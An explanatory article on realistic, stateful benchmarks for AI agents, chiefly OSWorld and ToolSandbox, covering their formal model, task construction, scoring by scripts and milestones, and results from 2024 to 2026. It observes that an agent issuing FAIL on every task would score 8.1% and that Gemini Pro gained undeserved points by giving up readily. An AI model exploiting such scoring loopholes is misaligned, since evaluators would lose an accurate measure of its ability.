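# Realistic, stateful environments in the evaluation of AI agents: OSWorld, ToolSandbox and their successors

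## What a stateful test is and how it differs from a fixed question set

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in repeated steps and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. The model is usually a large language model, which is trained to produce text and often to read images too. Agents edit spreadsheets, book travel, write code and handle customers' requests. Researchers measure how often they succeed by using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them.

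Most benchmarks for language models have been fixed question sets, which pair a list of questions with reference answers and a rule for comparing the model's answers with them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a reference answer. Exact matching works for an exam question but works badly for a request such as "move Friday's meeting to Monday", where the right result is a changed calendar, which no written answer can replace.

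Since 2024, many tests have given the agent working software to act on. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), the agent operates a real desktop inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) gives the agent functions that read and change a shared database, while a second language model plays the user.

### Environment, state and trajectory

The environment is the software and stored data that an agent acts on during a test. Its state is everything stored there at one moment, such as files, settings, messages and database rows. An environment is stateful if its response to an action depends on earlier actions. In ToolSandbox, for example, the function that sends a text message returns an error while the phone's cellular service is off, and works once the agent has switched the service on. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt,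 with observations, actions and results in order.

Xie and colleagues describe every OSWorld task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in the study of agents that learn by trial and error. It has five parts, $(S, O, A, T, R)$. Suppose the instruction is to rename the file draft.txt to final.txt.

- $S$ is the set of possible states. The starting state $s_0$ is the whole machine before the agent's first action: a folder open on the screen, draft.txt inside it, and every other file, window and setting.
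- $O$ is the set of observations, meaning what the agent gets to see. Here that is the instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with a text listing of the buttons and fields on the screen.
- $A$ is the set of actions: mouse and keyboard commands, plus WAIT, DONE (the task is finished) and FAIL (the task is impossible).
- $T: S \times A \to S$ is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and gives the next state. Pressing Enter in the name box turns a machine that holds draft.txt into one that holds final.txt.
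- $R: S \times A \to [0,1]$ is the reward function, which produces the score. For this task a short program could look in the folder at the end and return 1 if final.txt is there with the old contents and draft.txt is gone, and 0 otherwise.

The attempt then runs as a loop. The agent receives the first screenshot $o_0$ and clicks on the file, which is action $a_0$. The machine moves to state $s_1$, with the file highlighted, and the agent receives a new screenshot $o_1$. The agent presses the rename key, types the new name, presses Enter and issues DONE, which ends the loop. The loop also ends if the agent issues FAIL or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first OSWorld experiments. An agent also earns the reward if it correctly issues FAIL on an impossible task.

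"Partially observable" means that the screenshot shows only some of the state. A second file called final.txt may sit further down the folder, and the agent will learn of it only by scrolling or from an error message. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent still needs a memory because it never sees the whole state, so Xie and colleagues showed the agent its three most recent observations and actions.

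In this example, $R$ does not depend on the method the agent uses. A right-click menu, a keyboard shortcut and a typed command all earn the same score because they produce the same folder. A fixed question set is a very simple case of the model, with one observation, one action and no transition.

Writing $T$ as a function means that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A real computer is less predictable, because its operating system runs many processes at once, each at its own pace. For this reason, Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Windows AgentArena*, could not shorten their tests by speeding up the machine's clock and ran many machines in parallel instead. A live website is less predictable still, since its owner can redesign it at any time.

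### Computer-use tests before OSWorld

Small stateful tests existed well before 2024. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MiniWoB++, a set of miniature web tasks in a window of 160 by 210 pixels. The agent ticks checkboxes, fills in a form or deals with a tiny email inbox, and receives a reward of +1 or −1 at the end. MiniWoB++ extended the older MiniWoB set with longer tasks, shifting layouts and more varied wording. It has every part of the formal model, but its tasks don't resemble websites that people use.

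Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, enlarged the content and kept the interface simple. They filled a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon and collected 12,087 shopping instructions from crowd workers. The shop has four types of page, and the agent can only search or press a button. Its reward depends on the product the agent buys:

$$r = k \cdot \frac{a + b + p}{m + n + 1}$$

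The instruction asks for $m$ attributes, and the product has $a$ of them; $n$ and $b$ are the same counts for options such as colour. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 if it is not, and the factor $k$ lowers the score if the product is the wrong kind. For example, an instruction might ask for waterproof, soft-soled shoes in black and blue for under 90 dollars. An agent that buys a waterproof, hard-soled pair in black and blue for 80 dollars scores (1 + 1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75, regardless of how it found them.

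*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead used 137 real websites, but the model being tested cannot interact with them. Crowd workers demonstrated 2,350 tasks, and the researchers saved each page along the way. The model sees one saved page at a time, together with the correct earlier actions, and predicts the next action. A step is correct if the model picks an accepted element of the page and the right operation on it. A task is correct only if every step is correct.

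This design penalises correct alternatives, as Deng and colleagues acknowledged. An action that nobody recorded leads to no saved page, so it fails even if it would have worked. Even a small difference can count as an error. *ScribeAgent* (2024), a paper on an agent trained on other people's web workflows, reports that its agent was penalised for clicking on a text field before typing in it, as most people do, because the recorded action was to type at once.

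Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, measured the effect by running the same agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks twice, once against the recordings and once on the live sites with a person judging success. Their agent completed 3.3% of the tasks against the recordings and 37.8% on the live sites, so the recorded score was a poor guide to what it could do. They attribute the gap to the many ways each task can be completed, only one of which is recorded. Some of the gap must also come from recovery, because a live site lets an agent notice a wrong click and undo it.

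Testing on recordings may also rank agents wrongly. In the same experiment, a smaller model trained on Mind2Web beat the text-only GPT-4 on the recordings (4.4% to 1.1%) but lost to it on the live sites (8.9% to 13.3%). The live difference is four tasks out of 90, so this result alone proves little. *WebCanvas* (2024) reports a similar reversal on live sites a year after the recordings, but the sites had changed by then, which hurts a model trained on the old pages more than it hurts a general one.

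In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to combine realistic websites with interaction. They built four kinds of working website (a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a shop's management pages) from open-source software, loaded them with data from real counterparts, and ran them on their own machines. A script resets every site to the same starting state. For tasks that change something, a program checks the outcome, for instance whether an order now exists. OSWorld extended this approach from the browser to the whole desktop.

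### Tool-use tests before ToolSandbox

In a second group of tests, the agent writes calls to an API instead of using a screen. An API is a defined way for one program to request something from another, such as a weather report or a new calendar entry.

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) contains 73 runnable tools and 314 dialogues with 753 tool calls. Some of the tools change databases, and a predicted call counts as correct if it makes the same queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same result, which is a more lenient standard than comparing text. But the dialogues are scripted. If the user asks the agent to send a message to Anna and the agent replies "Which Anna?" where the script has a call to the address book, the next line of the dialogue stays the same. The test can therefore show whether a model takes a good next step from a given point in a dialogue, but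 not whether it would have reached that point itself or how it copes with the results of its own bad questions.

ToolEval, the test published with *ToolLLM* (2023), let models call real web services from a collection of more than 16,000 instead of using a script. A language model judged the attempts and agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on whether an attempt had passed. Lu and colleagues object that these services are stateless. A currency converter responds the same way regardless of what the agent called before it, so a test built from such services provides little evidence of whether an agent notices that one action must come before another.

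Live services also made ToolEval hard to repeat. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) reports that ToolEval's server was temporarily offline, so the team used its own accounts, some of which allowed only five calls a month to a given service. The team suspected that other services had changed enough to make some tasks unsolvable.

The early Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard avoided much of this trouble by checking the form of a call. Its program parses the call into a tree of function name and arguments and compares that with the expected tree. Patil, Mao and colleagues say in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) that this method extends easily to thousands of functions. By Lu and colleagues' count, the early tasks averaged 0.78 calls each, against 3.80 in ToolSandbox. Patil and colleagues have since added stateful tasks with several steps. They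 reported in 2025 that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, but that memory and long chains of decisions, which the older format did not test, remained open problems.

### Five things that "realistic" can mean

Nearly every test named so far has been advertised as realistic, and the word covers at least five separate properties.

"Realistic" can refer to the interface, meaning that the agent works through the same screens or functions as it would in use. It can also refer to the origin of the tasks. The field is weak on this point. Bean and colleagues found complete real-world tasks in fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed, and purpose-built tasks in 40.7%. The starting state can be realistic too. People tend to ask for help halfway through a job, with several windows open, and seldom on a freshly installed machine.

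Some changes during a task happen independently of the agent, such as mail arriving, colleagues editing the same document or a flight selling out. The formal model above omits these changes unless the designer adds them, because $T$ takes only the state and the agent's action as inputs. Finally, real users forget details, answer questions and change their minds. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that Mind2Web leaves out this behavior because it gives a single instruction at the outset.

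A test can be strong on one of these and weak on the next.

| Test | Interface | Origin of tasks | Starting state | What changes during the task | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Four simplified page types | Crowd workers, from real products | A search page | What the agent changes | One written instruction |
| Mind2Web | Saved copies of real pages | Crowd workers | First page of a recording | Nothing; the next recorded page follows | One written instruction |
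| WebArena | Working sites run by the testers | Annotators who explored the sites | Sites filled with data and user histories | What the agent changes | One written instruction |
| API-Bank | Runnable functions | Annotators, after a survey of 500 users | Databases with default entries | What the calls change | Scripted dialogue |
| OSWorld | Real applications, mouse and keyboard | Forums, tutorials, older benchmarks, the researchers' own ideas | Work in progress | What the agent changes; live web data in some tasks | One written instruction |
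| ToolSandbox | Python functions | Two in-house experts | Settings and databases chosen for each task | What the agent changes | A language model |

The fifth column is the emptiest. None of the six includes an outside event, such as an incoming message, as a deliberate part of the task.

### Validity, reproducibility and coverage

Making a test more realistic is worthwhile only if it makes the score more meaningful. The terms for judging this come from psychological testing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting of use. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts performance in actual use, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats it as one kind of evidence for construct validity.

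A test can have high ecological validity and still be a poor measure of a particular skill. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), scores on web benchmarks depend on how often agents run into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. A live site full of CAPTCHAs has high ecological validity, because a deployed agent would meet them too, but they make the test a worse measure of how well the agent finds its way around a website. A convincing environment doesn't guarantee ecological validity either. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) names WebArena among the tests whose ecological validity researchers must establish for each intended use, since a product's tools, permissions and rules may differ from those in the test. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 31.2% of the benchmark papers compared their test with a more realistic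 setting.

The remaining two terms, reproducibility and coverage, describe properties that realism tends to reduce. Reproducibility is the degree to which repeating a test under the stated conditions gives the same result. Coverage is the range of software, tasks and situations that a test samples. Mind2Web could span 137 websites because nobody had to keep them running, while WebArena's developers had to run their own sites and offer four main kinds. ToolEval used thousands of live services and proved hard to repeat, while ToolSandbox fixes the starting state for each task and has 34 tools. The question for all these tests is how far designers can raise construct, ecological and predictive validity without giving up reproducibility and coverage.

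## How OSWorld turns a desktop computer into a test

In OSWorld, the agent uses ordinary programs on Ubuntu, a free version of Linux, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the Thunderbird mail program. To turn this desktop into a test, OSWorld adds the same starting point for every attempt and a score at the end. One task, in which the agent brings a user's accounts up to date, shows how these work.

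### The task file

The user in this task keeps a spreadsheet of expenses and has pictures of some recent receipts. The agent must enter the new transactions in the spreadsheet. A single configuration file defines the task, and Xie and colleagues reproduce it in their paper. These are its main parts:

| Part of the file | Content in the bookkeeping task |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Update the bookkeeping sheet with the recent transactions |
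| Setup | Download the spreadsheet and the receipt images to the desktop, then open the spreadsheet |
| Post-processing | Bring the spreadsheet window to the front |
| Result | Fetch the spreadsheet from the virtual machine |
| Expected result | Fetch a correctly completed spreadsheet from online storage |
| Scoring function | Compare the two spreadsheets over a listed range of cells |

The file does not prescribe the agent's steps. OSWorld's documentation describes other fields, such as the web page that inspired the task and the applications it involves. One field rates how likely the task's surroundings are to change, with "low" for work on a stored slide deck and "high" for a website whose owner often updates it.

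### Restoring the machine and imitating work in progress

A program on the host computer reads the file and starts the virtual machine. It then returns the machine to a snapshot, a saved copy of its complete state at one moment. This restores anything an earlier agent deleted or broke. The virtual machine also protects the host, because any damage an agent does is confined to the simulated computer.

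Next, the host follows the setup instructions by downloading the spreadsheet and the receipts, copying them into the virtual machine over a local network connection and opening the spreadsheet. Other tasks need more preparation, such as a script that turns an open presentation to its fifth page before the agent takes over.

Some instructions make sense only in a particular starting state. In one task, the user wants an image copied "to where my cursor is located". In another, the user has closed LibreOffice's slide panel by accident and can't get it back. A third user is halfway through an email and wants the agent to attach a bill without sending or closing the message.

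Saving one snapshot per task would preserve such moments most exactly. Xie and colleagues rejected this because a snapshot also records irrelevant hardware state, so each one takes up gigabytes. Storing and distributing snapshots for all 369 tasks would take at least several hundred gigabytes. Instead, they let many tasks share a snapshot and used short scripts to set up the differences between them. This also makes the test easier to extend, since a new task needs only a new file and perhaps a new scoring function. The OSWorld documentation now marks the field that names a task's snapshot as deprecated, in favour of setup scripts.

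Scripts are less exact than snapshots because a script may fetch something from the internet each time it runs. The documentation includes a task in which the user wants the current web page saved as a PDF under its default filename. The setup script opens a live blog post, and the scoring script later makes its own PDF from the same address and compares it with the agent's. If the blogger corrects a sentence, both PDFs change and the task still works. But the scoring script looks for the agent's file under the page's original title, so if the blogger renamed the post, Chrome would suggest a different filename and an agent that completed the task correctly would fail.

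### What the agent receives and what it can do

The agent can receive the state of the machine in two forms. The first is a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot of the whole desktop, including the mouse pointer. The second is the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that operating systems provide for tools such as screen readers. It lists each button, field and label with its name and position.

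A raw tree usually exceeds a million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Xie and colleagues therefore kept only visible, usable elements of certain types. For each element, they kept only its type, name, text, position and size. After this filtering, about 90% of the screens they sampled fitted into 6,000 tokens.

An agent's input affects what it can do in a given task. In the bookkeeping task, an agent that receives screenshots can open a receipt and read the amount. An agent that receives only the accessibility tree can tell that an image is open, but would have to find another way to get the numbers in it.

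The agent replies with a few lines of Python code that control the mouse and keyboard. It can click at a point such as (300, 540), drag, scroll, type text or press a key combination. Xie and colleagues point out that earlier web tests left out ordinary actions, such as right-clicking or holding down the control key to select several items, which limited what an agent could learn to do. A single reply may contain several actions with short pauses between them, or a loop. The 15-step limit in the first experiments therefore applied to replies, and one reply could fill in a whole row of the spreadsheet.

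Besides DONE and FAIL, which end the attempt, the agent can reply WAIT to give a slow program time to respond. The prompt urged agents not to choose FAIL lightly. It also gave them the machine's password, because some tasks need administrator rights. Each attempt had a 30-minute limit, since an agent can leave the machine stuck.

When the agent issues DONE or runs out of steps, the host takes over. In the bookkeeping task, it brings the spreadsheet to the front, copies the file out of the virtual machine and runs the scoring function, which compares the file's cells with those of the completed reference sheet. In some tasks, post-processing also saves the open file, so an agent that enters the right data but doesn't save it can still pass.

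### Making the 369 tasks

Nine computer science students, who also co-wrote the paper, made the tasks over more than three months. They spent about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task. About 650 of those hours went to tasks within one application, 750 to tasks that span several, and 400 to checking. Setting up a task's starting state took about an hour, and writing and testing its scoring script took about two.

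The students looked for single-application tasks in official guides, forums such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, video tips on YouTube and TikTok, and courses on Coursera and Udemy. They chose examples partly by the number of views and votes. Tasks across several applications were harder to find, so the students combined existing examples or invented tasks based on daily life. OSWorld has 268 tasks in a single application and 101 across several.

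OSWorld adapts 84 of its 369 tasks from older benchmarks, including Mind2Web and GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The full set has 302 different starting states and 134 different scoring functions.

These methods make the tasks more plausibly realistic than instructions that crowd workers wrote to order, but they also introduce a bias. People post questions about things that puzzle them, such as a hidden setting, and seldom about the routine work that fills most of their day. Tasks that span several applications are closer to routine work, but the students relied most on their imagination to write them.

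Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible. Most come from real users who asked for a feature that the software had dropped or never had. These tasks test whether an agent can recognise when a task can't be done, which a useful assistant must be able to do. However, an agent that issued FAIL on every task without trying would score 8.1% overall. It would score 38% on the image editor GIMP, where ten of the 26 tasks are impossible.

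To catch faulty tasks, two students who had not worked on a given task tried to complete it and reported any unclear instructions or wrong scores. The team then ran four more rounds of checks during its experiments. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that more checking would have found more errors, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (July 2025) announced a repaired version of the test.

OSWorld's use of Ubuntu is a compromise between realism and access. Xie and colleagues cite figures for 2023 showing that Windows ran on 69.5% of desktop computers and Linux on 3.1%. But anyone may copy and distribute Ubuntu and its open-source applications, whereas Windows needs a licence and Apple does not permit macOS on other companies' machines. OSWorld therefore tests office work in LibreOffice, although many more people use Microsoft Office.

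### The human baseline

Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task. The participants had basic computer skills but had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. Under the same conditions, the success rate on 100 tasks sampled from WebArena was 88% and the median time was 35 seconds.

The comparison supports the claim that OSWorld's tasks are longer and harder than those of an earlier interactive test. The 72.36% figure is less useful as a measure of general human ability because the participants were newcomers, and someone who uses GIMP every week would probably do better on the GIMP tasks. The participants succeeded on about 85% of tasks that took less than a minute and 81% of those that took one to three minutes, but only 50% of those that took longer.

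### The first results, from 2024

The results that Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 show how much a score can depend on the form of the input, although the models they tested are now obsolete. Besides the screenshot and the tree, the researchers tried Set-of-Mark, which draws numbered boxes around the elements on the screen so that the agent can ask to click on box 12 without working out its coordinates. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by five of the model families they tested.

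| Model (2024) | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both | Numbered boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text) and GPT-4V (images) | 12.24 | 5.26 | 12.17 | 11.77 |
| GPT-4o | 11.36 | 5.03 | 11.21 | 4.59 |
| Gemini Pro (text) and Gemini Pro Vision | 2.37 | 5.80 | 3.48 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.81 | 5.40 | 5.10 | 7.79 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 2.42 | 4.41 | 6.72 |

The best result, 12.24%, came from a model that received no screenshot. GPT-4V scored more than twice as high with the tree and the screenshot as with the screenshot alone, which suggests that it often chose the right action but couldn't locate the right spot on the screen from the image. The numbered boxes helped Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro but not GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suspect that the boxes add clutter on screens with many elements, such as spreadsheets.

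Most of these scores are too low to support fine comparisons. Of the 26 combinations of model and input in the study, 21 scored below the 8.1% that an agent could earn by issuing FAIL every time. Xie and colleagues noticed that Gemini Pro, when given only screenshots, tended to give up too readily and issue FAIL, which earned it undeserved points on the impossible tasks.

The models' success rates also varied by type of task, while the human participants' rate stayed between 70% and 75% in all five categories. The models did best on operating-system tasks, many of which they could solve by typing commands, and worst on spreadsheets and on tasks that span several applications. No model completed more than 7.6% of the tasks that span several applications.

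### What the real interface exposed

The most common error in 2024 was a misplaced click. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. The agent often described the correct plan in its code comments and then missed the button. Simplified interfaces had made this error rare or impossible because they didn't require agents to hit a target on a screen. An agent in WebShop chooses from a list of buttons, and a model in Mind2Web picks an element of the page.

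One wrong click often led to others, which cannot happen in a test on recorded pages. Some agents clicked the same wrong place until they ran out of steps. Others opened a menu or an unrelated program by accident and could not get back. On real web pages, agents left pop-ups open and followed advertisements.

Xie and colleagues also tested how untidy screens affect agents. They took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V did comparatively well, with a success rate of about 51%, and changed the starting screen by moving the application's window, shrinking it to its minimum size or covering the screen with irrelevant programs. A person would hardly notice most of these changes, but the agents' performance fell by 60% to 80%. The agents could sometimes switch to the right window but failed to enlarge it. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 28 tasks, but a test that always began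 with one tidy, full-sized window would have missed the problem.

Claude 3 Opus was competitive with GPT-4V on common benchmarks of the time, yet scored 2.8 to 7.8 points lower on OSWorld, depending on the input. Xie and colleagues found that its general plans were good but it got details wrong. For example, it treated double-clicking a file as a way to select it and mistook column B of a spreadsheet for column C.

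A real desktop also gives agents ways to bypass the graphical interface. One task asked the agent to cut a section out of a video using GIMP, but the agent used a command-line program instead. In another task, the agent opened a terminal and extracted a film's subtitles with two commands, which was a good solution. Xie and colleagues wanted to allow both interfaces because people use both. An OSWorld score therefore mixes skill with windows and menus and skill with commands, which matters for construct validity because two agents can reach the same score with different shares of each.

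### Windows Agent Arena

OSWorld included 43 Windows tasks, which its designers adapted from the Ubuntu set to see whether results carry over. GPT-4V completed 4.88% of the tasks on Ubuntu and 2.55% on Windows, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two. Xie and colleagues concluded that lessons from one system transfer reliably to the other, but this is weak evidence, since 2.55% of 43 tasks is about one success.

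Windows Agent Arena, which Bonatti and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a much fuller port, with 154 tasks in 11 programs. About two thirds are OSWorld tasks that the team converted by changing file paths, rewriting Linux commands for Windows and correcting some of the starting states and scoring functions. The rest are new and cover Windows programs such as File Explorer, Settings, Paint and Clock. Documents and spreadsheets still open in LibreOffice, so the test leaves out Microsoft Office.

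The team also changed how the test runs. OSWorld could run several virtual machines side by side on one computer, but a typical computer has room for only a few. Bonatti and colleagues estimate that running a few hundred tasks one after another takes a day or more. They put each virtual machine in a container, a self-contained software package, and spread the containers across Microsoft's cloud service. With enough machines, the whole test finishes in 20 minutes.

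The Windows licence does not allow Bonatti and colleagues to distribute a ready-made snapshot of the starting state, so each user downloads a trial copy of Windows 11 from Microsoft and runs scripts to prepare it. Two teams that do this months apart may end up with slightly different machines, a risk that a shared Ubuntu snapshot avoids.

The team's agent, Navi, completed 19.5% of the tasks in 2024, and people working without help completed 74.5%. Human success ranged from 91.7% on the small Windows utilities to 42.8% on the VLC media player. An agent's low score on VLC may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the agent.

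### Scores in 2026

Current results refer to OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. Eight of its 369 tasks depend on Google Drive, and changes of network address can block their setup. Developers may leave these tasks out, so some scores cover 361 tasks and others all 369. To appear on the official list, developers either let the OSWorld team run their agent or, if the team trusts their institution, share the agent's trajectories.

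Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official list as of August 7, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the single models with 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 83.4% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 80.7%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent had the highest score overall, 90.2%. It is a framework that organises models into a fixed workflow and lets them act by writing code as well as clicking.

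Steel.dev, a site that collects the developers' own announcements, lists similar figures, including 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, reached 82.0% in September.

Claude Fable 5 and the other leading single models on the official list worked without the accessibility tree. In 2024, GPT-4V had performed worst when given only screenshots. Xie and colleagues still argued that screenshots alone should eventually become the standard input, because some software provides a poor accessibility tree or none.

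Better models, higher step limits and improved harnesses all contributed to the rise from 12% to 86%. Agents now usually have 100 steps, up from 15 in the first experiments. On Yutori's copy of the list, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The harness is the software that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its commands. According to Steel.dev, Claude Mythos Preview went from 79.6% to 85.4% when Anthropic revised its harness, including a fix to the tool for zooming in on the screen. That gain is larger than the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1, so a difference of two or three points between models from different developers may reflect the harness.

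The leading scores on both lists, all above 80%, exceed the human figure of 72.36%. The comparison is loose because the human participants worked on the tasks before they were repaired and used unfamiliar software. Still, it shows that the best agents now complete more of these short tasks than a computer science student who is new to the programs. With little room left for improvement, developers have, according to Steel.dev, begun to report results for newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on OSWorld 2.0.

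## How ToolSandbox tests tools that share a changing state

In 2024, many agents failed on OSWorld because they clicked in the wrong place. ToolSandbox has no screen, and its agent instead calls functions of the kind a phone's assistant might use, such as searching contacts or sending a text message. Lu and colleagues built the test at Apple to study a different difficulty. The functions share stored data, so one call can determine whether the next one works.

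### Tools, stored data and messages

Each of the 34 tools is a Python function with a name, a description and a stated type for each input. ToolSandbox converts this information into a standard format for the agent, which replies with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The tool for sending text messages, for example, takes a phone number and the text.

The tools cover 11 areas, including contacts, reminders, maps, weather and share prices. Each area has one broad search tool, so an agent calls the same weather tool to find the humidity or the lowest temperature. Areas with stored data also have at least one tool that changes it.

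Lu and colleagues call the stored data the world state. It consists of four databases, for contacts, messages, reminders and settings, and the agent can reach them only through the tools. Four of the settings make some tools depend on others:

- Cellular service must be on before the agent can send a message.
- Wi-Fi must be on for tools that use outside web services, such as the share-price search.
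- The location service must be on for any tool that uses the phone's current position.
- Low-battery mode must be off before the agent can turn on any of the other three.

In all, 44% of the tools read, change or depend on the world state.

Lu and colleagues give every test three roles. The user is a language model with a goal, the agent is the model under test, and the execution environment is the program that runs the agent's tool calls and returns the result or an error. The role that receives a message sends the next one, so at each step the agent can either ask the user a question or call a tool. The user ends the conversation by calling its only tool.

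ToolSandbox keeps all messages in a single record, the message bus, but by default each role sees only the messages it sent or received. The user therefore never sees the agent's failed calls, much as a person who asks for a text to be sent doesn't see the errors that occur along the way. ToolSandbox also saves a snapshot of the databases at every turn (one message from any role), and the scoring program later uses these snapshots.

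### A text message that will not send

In the main example that Lu and colleagues give, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The user doesn't mention the setting. A successful attempt runs as follows:

1. The agent asks the user for the missing details, such as the recipient and the text.
2. It searches the contacts for the recipient's phone number.
3. It calls the message tool and receives a connection error.
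4. It turns on cellular service, which changes a value in the settings database.
5. It calls the message tool again with the same inputs, and the message appears in the message database.

The calls in steps 3 and 5 are identical, but one fails and the other succeeds because the state changed between them. The agent has to work out the problem from the error, find the tool that fixes it and remember to return to the original task.

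A harder version starts with low-battery mode on as well. When the agent tries to turn on cellular service, it gets a permission error. It must then work back to its original task by turning off low-battery mode, turning on cellular service, and sending the message. Models in 2024 often lost track of the remaining steps in such chains. In one attempt, GPT-4 turned off low-battery mode and then requested the phone's location before turning on the location service.

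### Milestones and minefields

An agent could complete this task in several ways. It could check the settings first and avoid the error, or look up the phone number after fixing the connection. Comparing its calls with one model answer would penalise some of these routes. The designers instead list milestones, which are events that must happen. The text message has four:

1. The cellular setting changes to on.
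2. The agent searches the contacts with the right inputs.
3. The agent calls the message tool with the right inputs.
4. The message database contains a message with the right phone number and roughly the right text.

Milestones 1 and 2 can happen in either order, but both must come before milestone 3, which must come before milestone 4. These rules form a directed acyclic graph. Each arrow in the graph points from one milestone to another that must come later, and following the arrows never leads back to the same milestone.

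To score a trajectory, a program compares every milestone with the snapshot from every turn and gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It then considers all the ways of matching milestones to turns, rejects those that break the order, and keeps the match with the highest average similarity. With $m$ milestones $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and with $f(v_i)$ as the snapshot matched to milestone $v_i$, the result is

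$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_{f} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, f(v_i))$$

where $f$ ranges over the matches that respect the order. In the example, the agent's first call to the message tool already has the right inputs, so it resembles milestone 3. But it comes before the agent turns on cellular service, and using it would put milestone 3 ahead of milestone 1. The program therefore matches milestone 3 to the second call.

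The program calculates the similarity by comparing database columns, using a method the designers chose for each column. A phone number must match exactly, while a message's text receives a ROUGE-L score, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. The program then combines the column scores with a geometric mean, which for two columns is the square root of the product of their scores. If the milestone involves several rows, the program finds the best overall pairing between them and the rows in the snapshot.

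Suppose the expected text is "I will be ten minutes late" and the agent sends "Sorry, I will be late tonight" to the right number. Both texts have six words and share four in the same order, so the ROUGE-L score is 4/6, or 0.67. The phone number scores 1. The similarity for milestone 4 is the geometric mean of these two scores, √(1 × 0.67) = 0.82. If the other three milestones each score 1, the total is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.82) / 4 = 0.95. A wrong phone number would reduce the similarity for milestone 4 to 0 regardless of the text, because a geometric mean is 0 if any of its values is 0.

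Minefields are events that must not happen. Lu and colleagues use them mainly in tasks they have made impossible by withholding a necessary tool. In one, the user asks how long it is until a holiday, but the agent has no tool that gives the current time. It still has a tool that calculates the difference between two times, and any use of that tool is a minefield, since the agent would have to invent one of the inputs. GPT-4 used the tool with an invented input and scored 0.

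The program computes a score for the minefields, $\text{score}_{M-}$, in the same way as for the milestones. The final score is

$$\text{score} = \text{score}_{M+} \times \mathbb{I}(\text{score}_{M-} = 0)$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the trajectory matches no minefield at all and 0 otherwise. A trajectory with a milestone score of 0.95 therefore keeps its 0.95 or drops to 0.

Some checks connect two milestones. One verifies that nothing in a database changed between them, which catches unwanted side effects. Another checks that the agent used the output of an earlier tool call as input to a later one, which can expose an invented value even if it looks plausible.

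This method shows where an attempt broke down. In one trajectory, GPT-4o reached the turn limit before completing the task, but the milestones showed that it had fixed the settings and found the phone's location. Because the score includes partial credit, an average of 73 does not mean that the agent completed 73% of its tasks. An agent that turns on cellular service and finds the phone number, but stops before sending the message, still earns 0.5. The score also doesn't reflect how many steps the agent needed, so Lu and colleagues report the number of turns separately.

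### The 1,032 test cases

Two specialists at Apple wrote and checked the test cases. One started with simple requests that needed a single tool call, such as creating a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a time and place given in numbers, and then wrote harder versions of each. The user might say "tomorrow 5PM" and name a shop, so the agent had to find the date and the coordinates. The Wi-Fi might be off, which blocked the search for the shop, or the agent might have no access to the current time, which made the task impossible. The other specialist then played the agent to confirm that the tasks and milestones worked, and the team ran at least four rounds of tests with AI models.

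The table shows the categories, which overlap, and the average score of GPT-4o, the best model in 2024.

| Category | Cases | What the agent faces | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool call | 152 | One call is enough | 87.8 |
| Multiple tool calls | 656 | Several calls, often in a certain order | 80.1 |
| Single user turn | 584 | The first message contains everything needed | 84.2 |
| Multiple user turns | 224 | The agent must ask for details | 74.7 |
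| State dependency | 192 | A setting blocks a tool | 84.0 |
| Canonicalisation | 472 | Everyday wording needs converting, such as "this Friday" into a date | 76.6 |
| Insufficient information | 224 | A necessary tool is missing | 42.0 |

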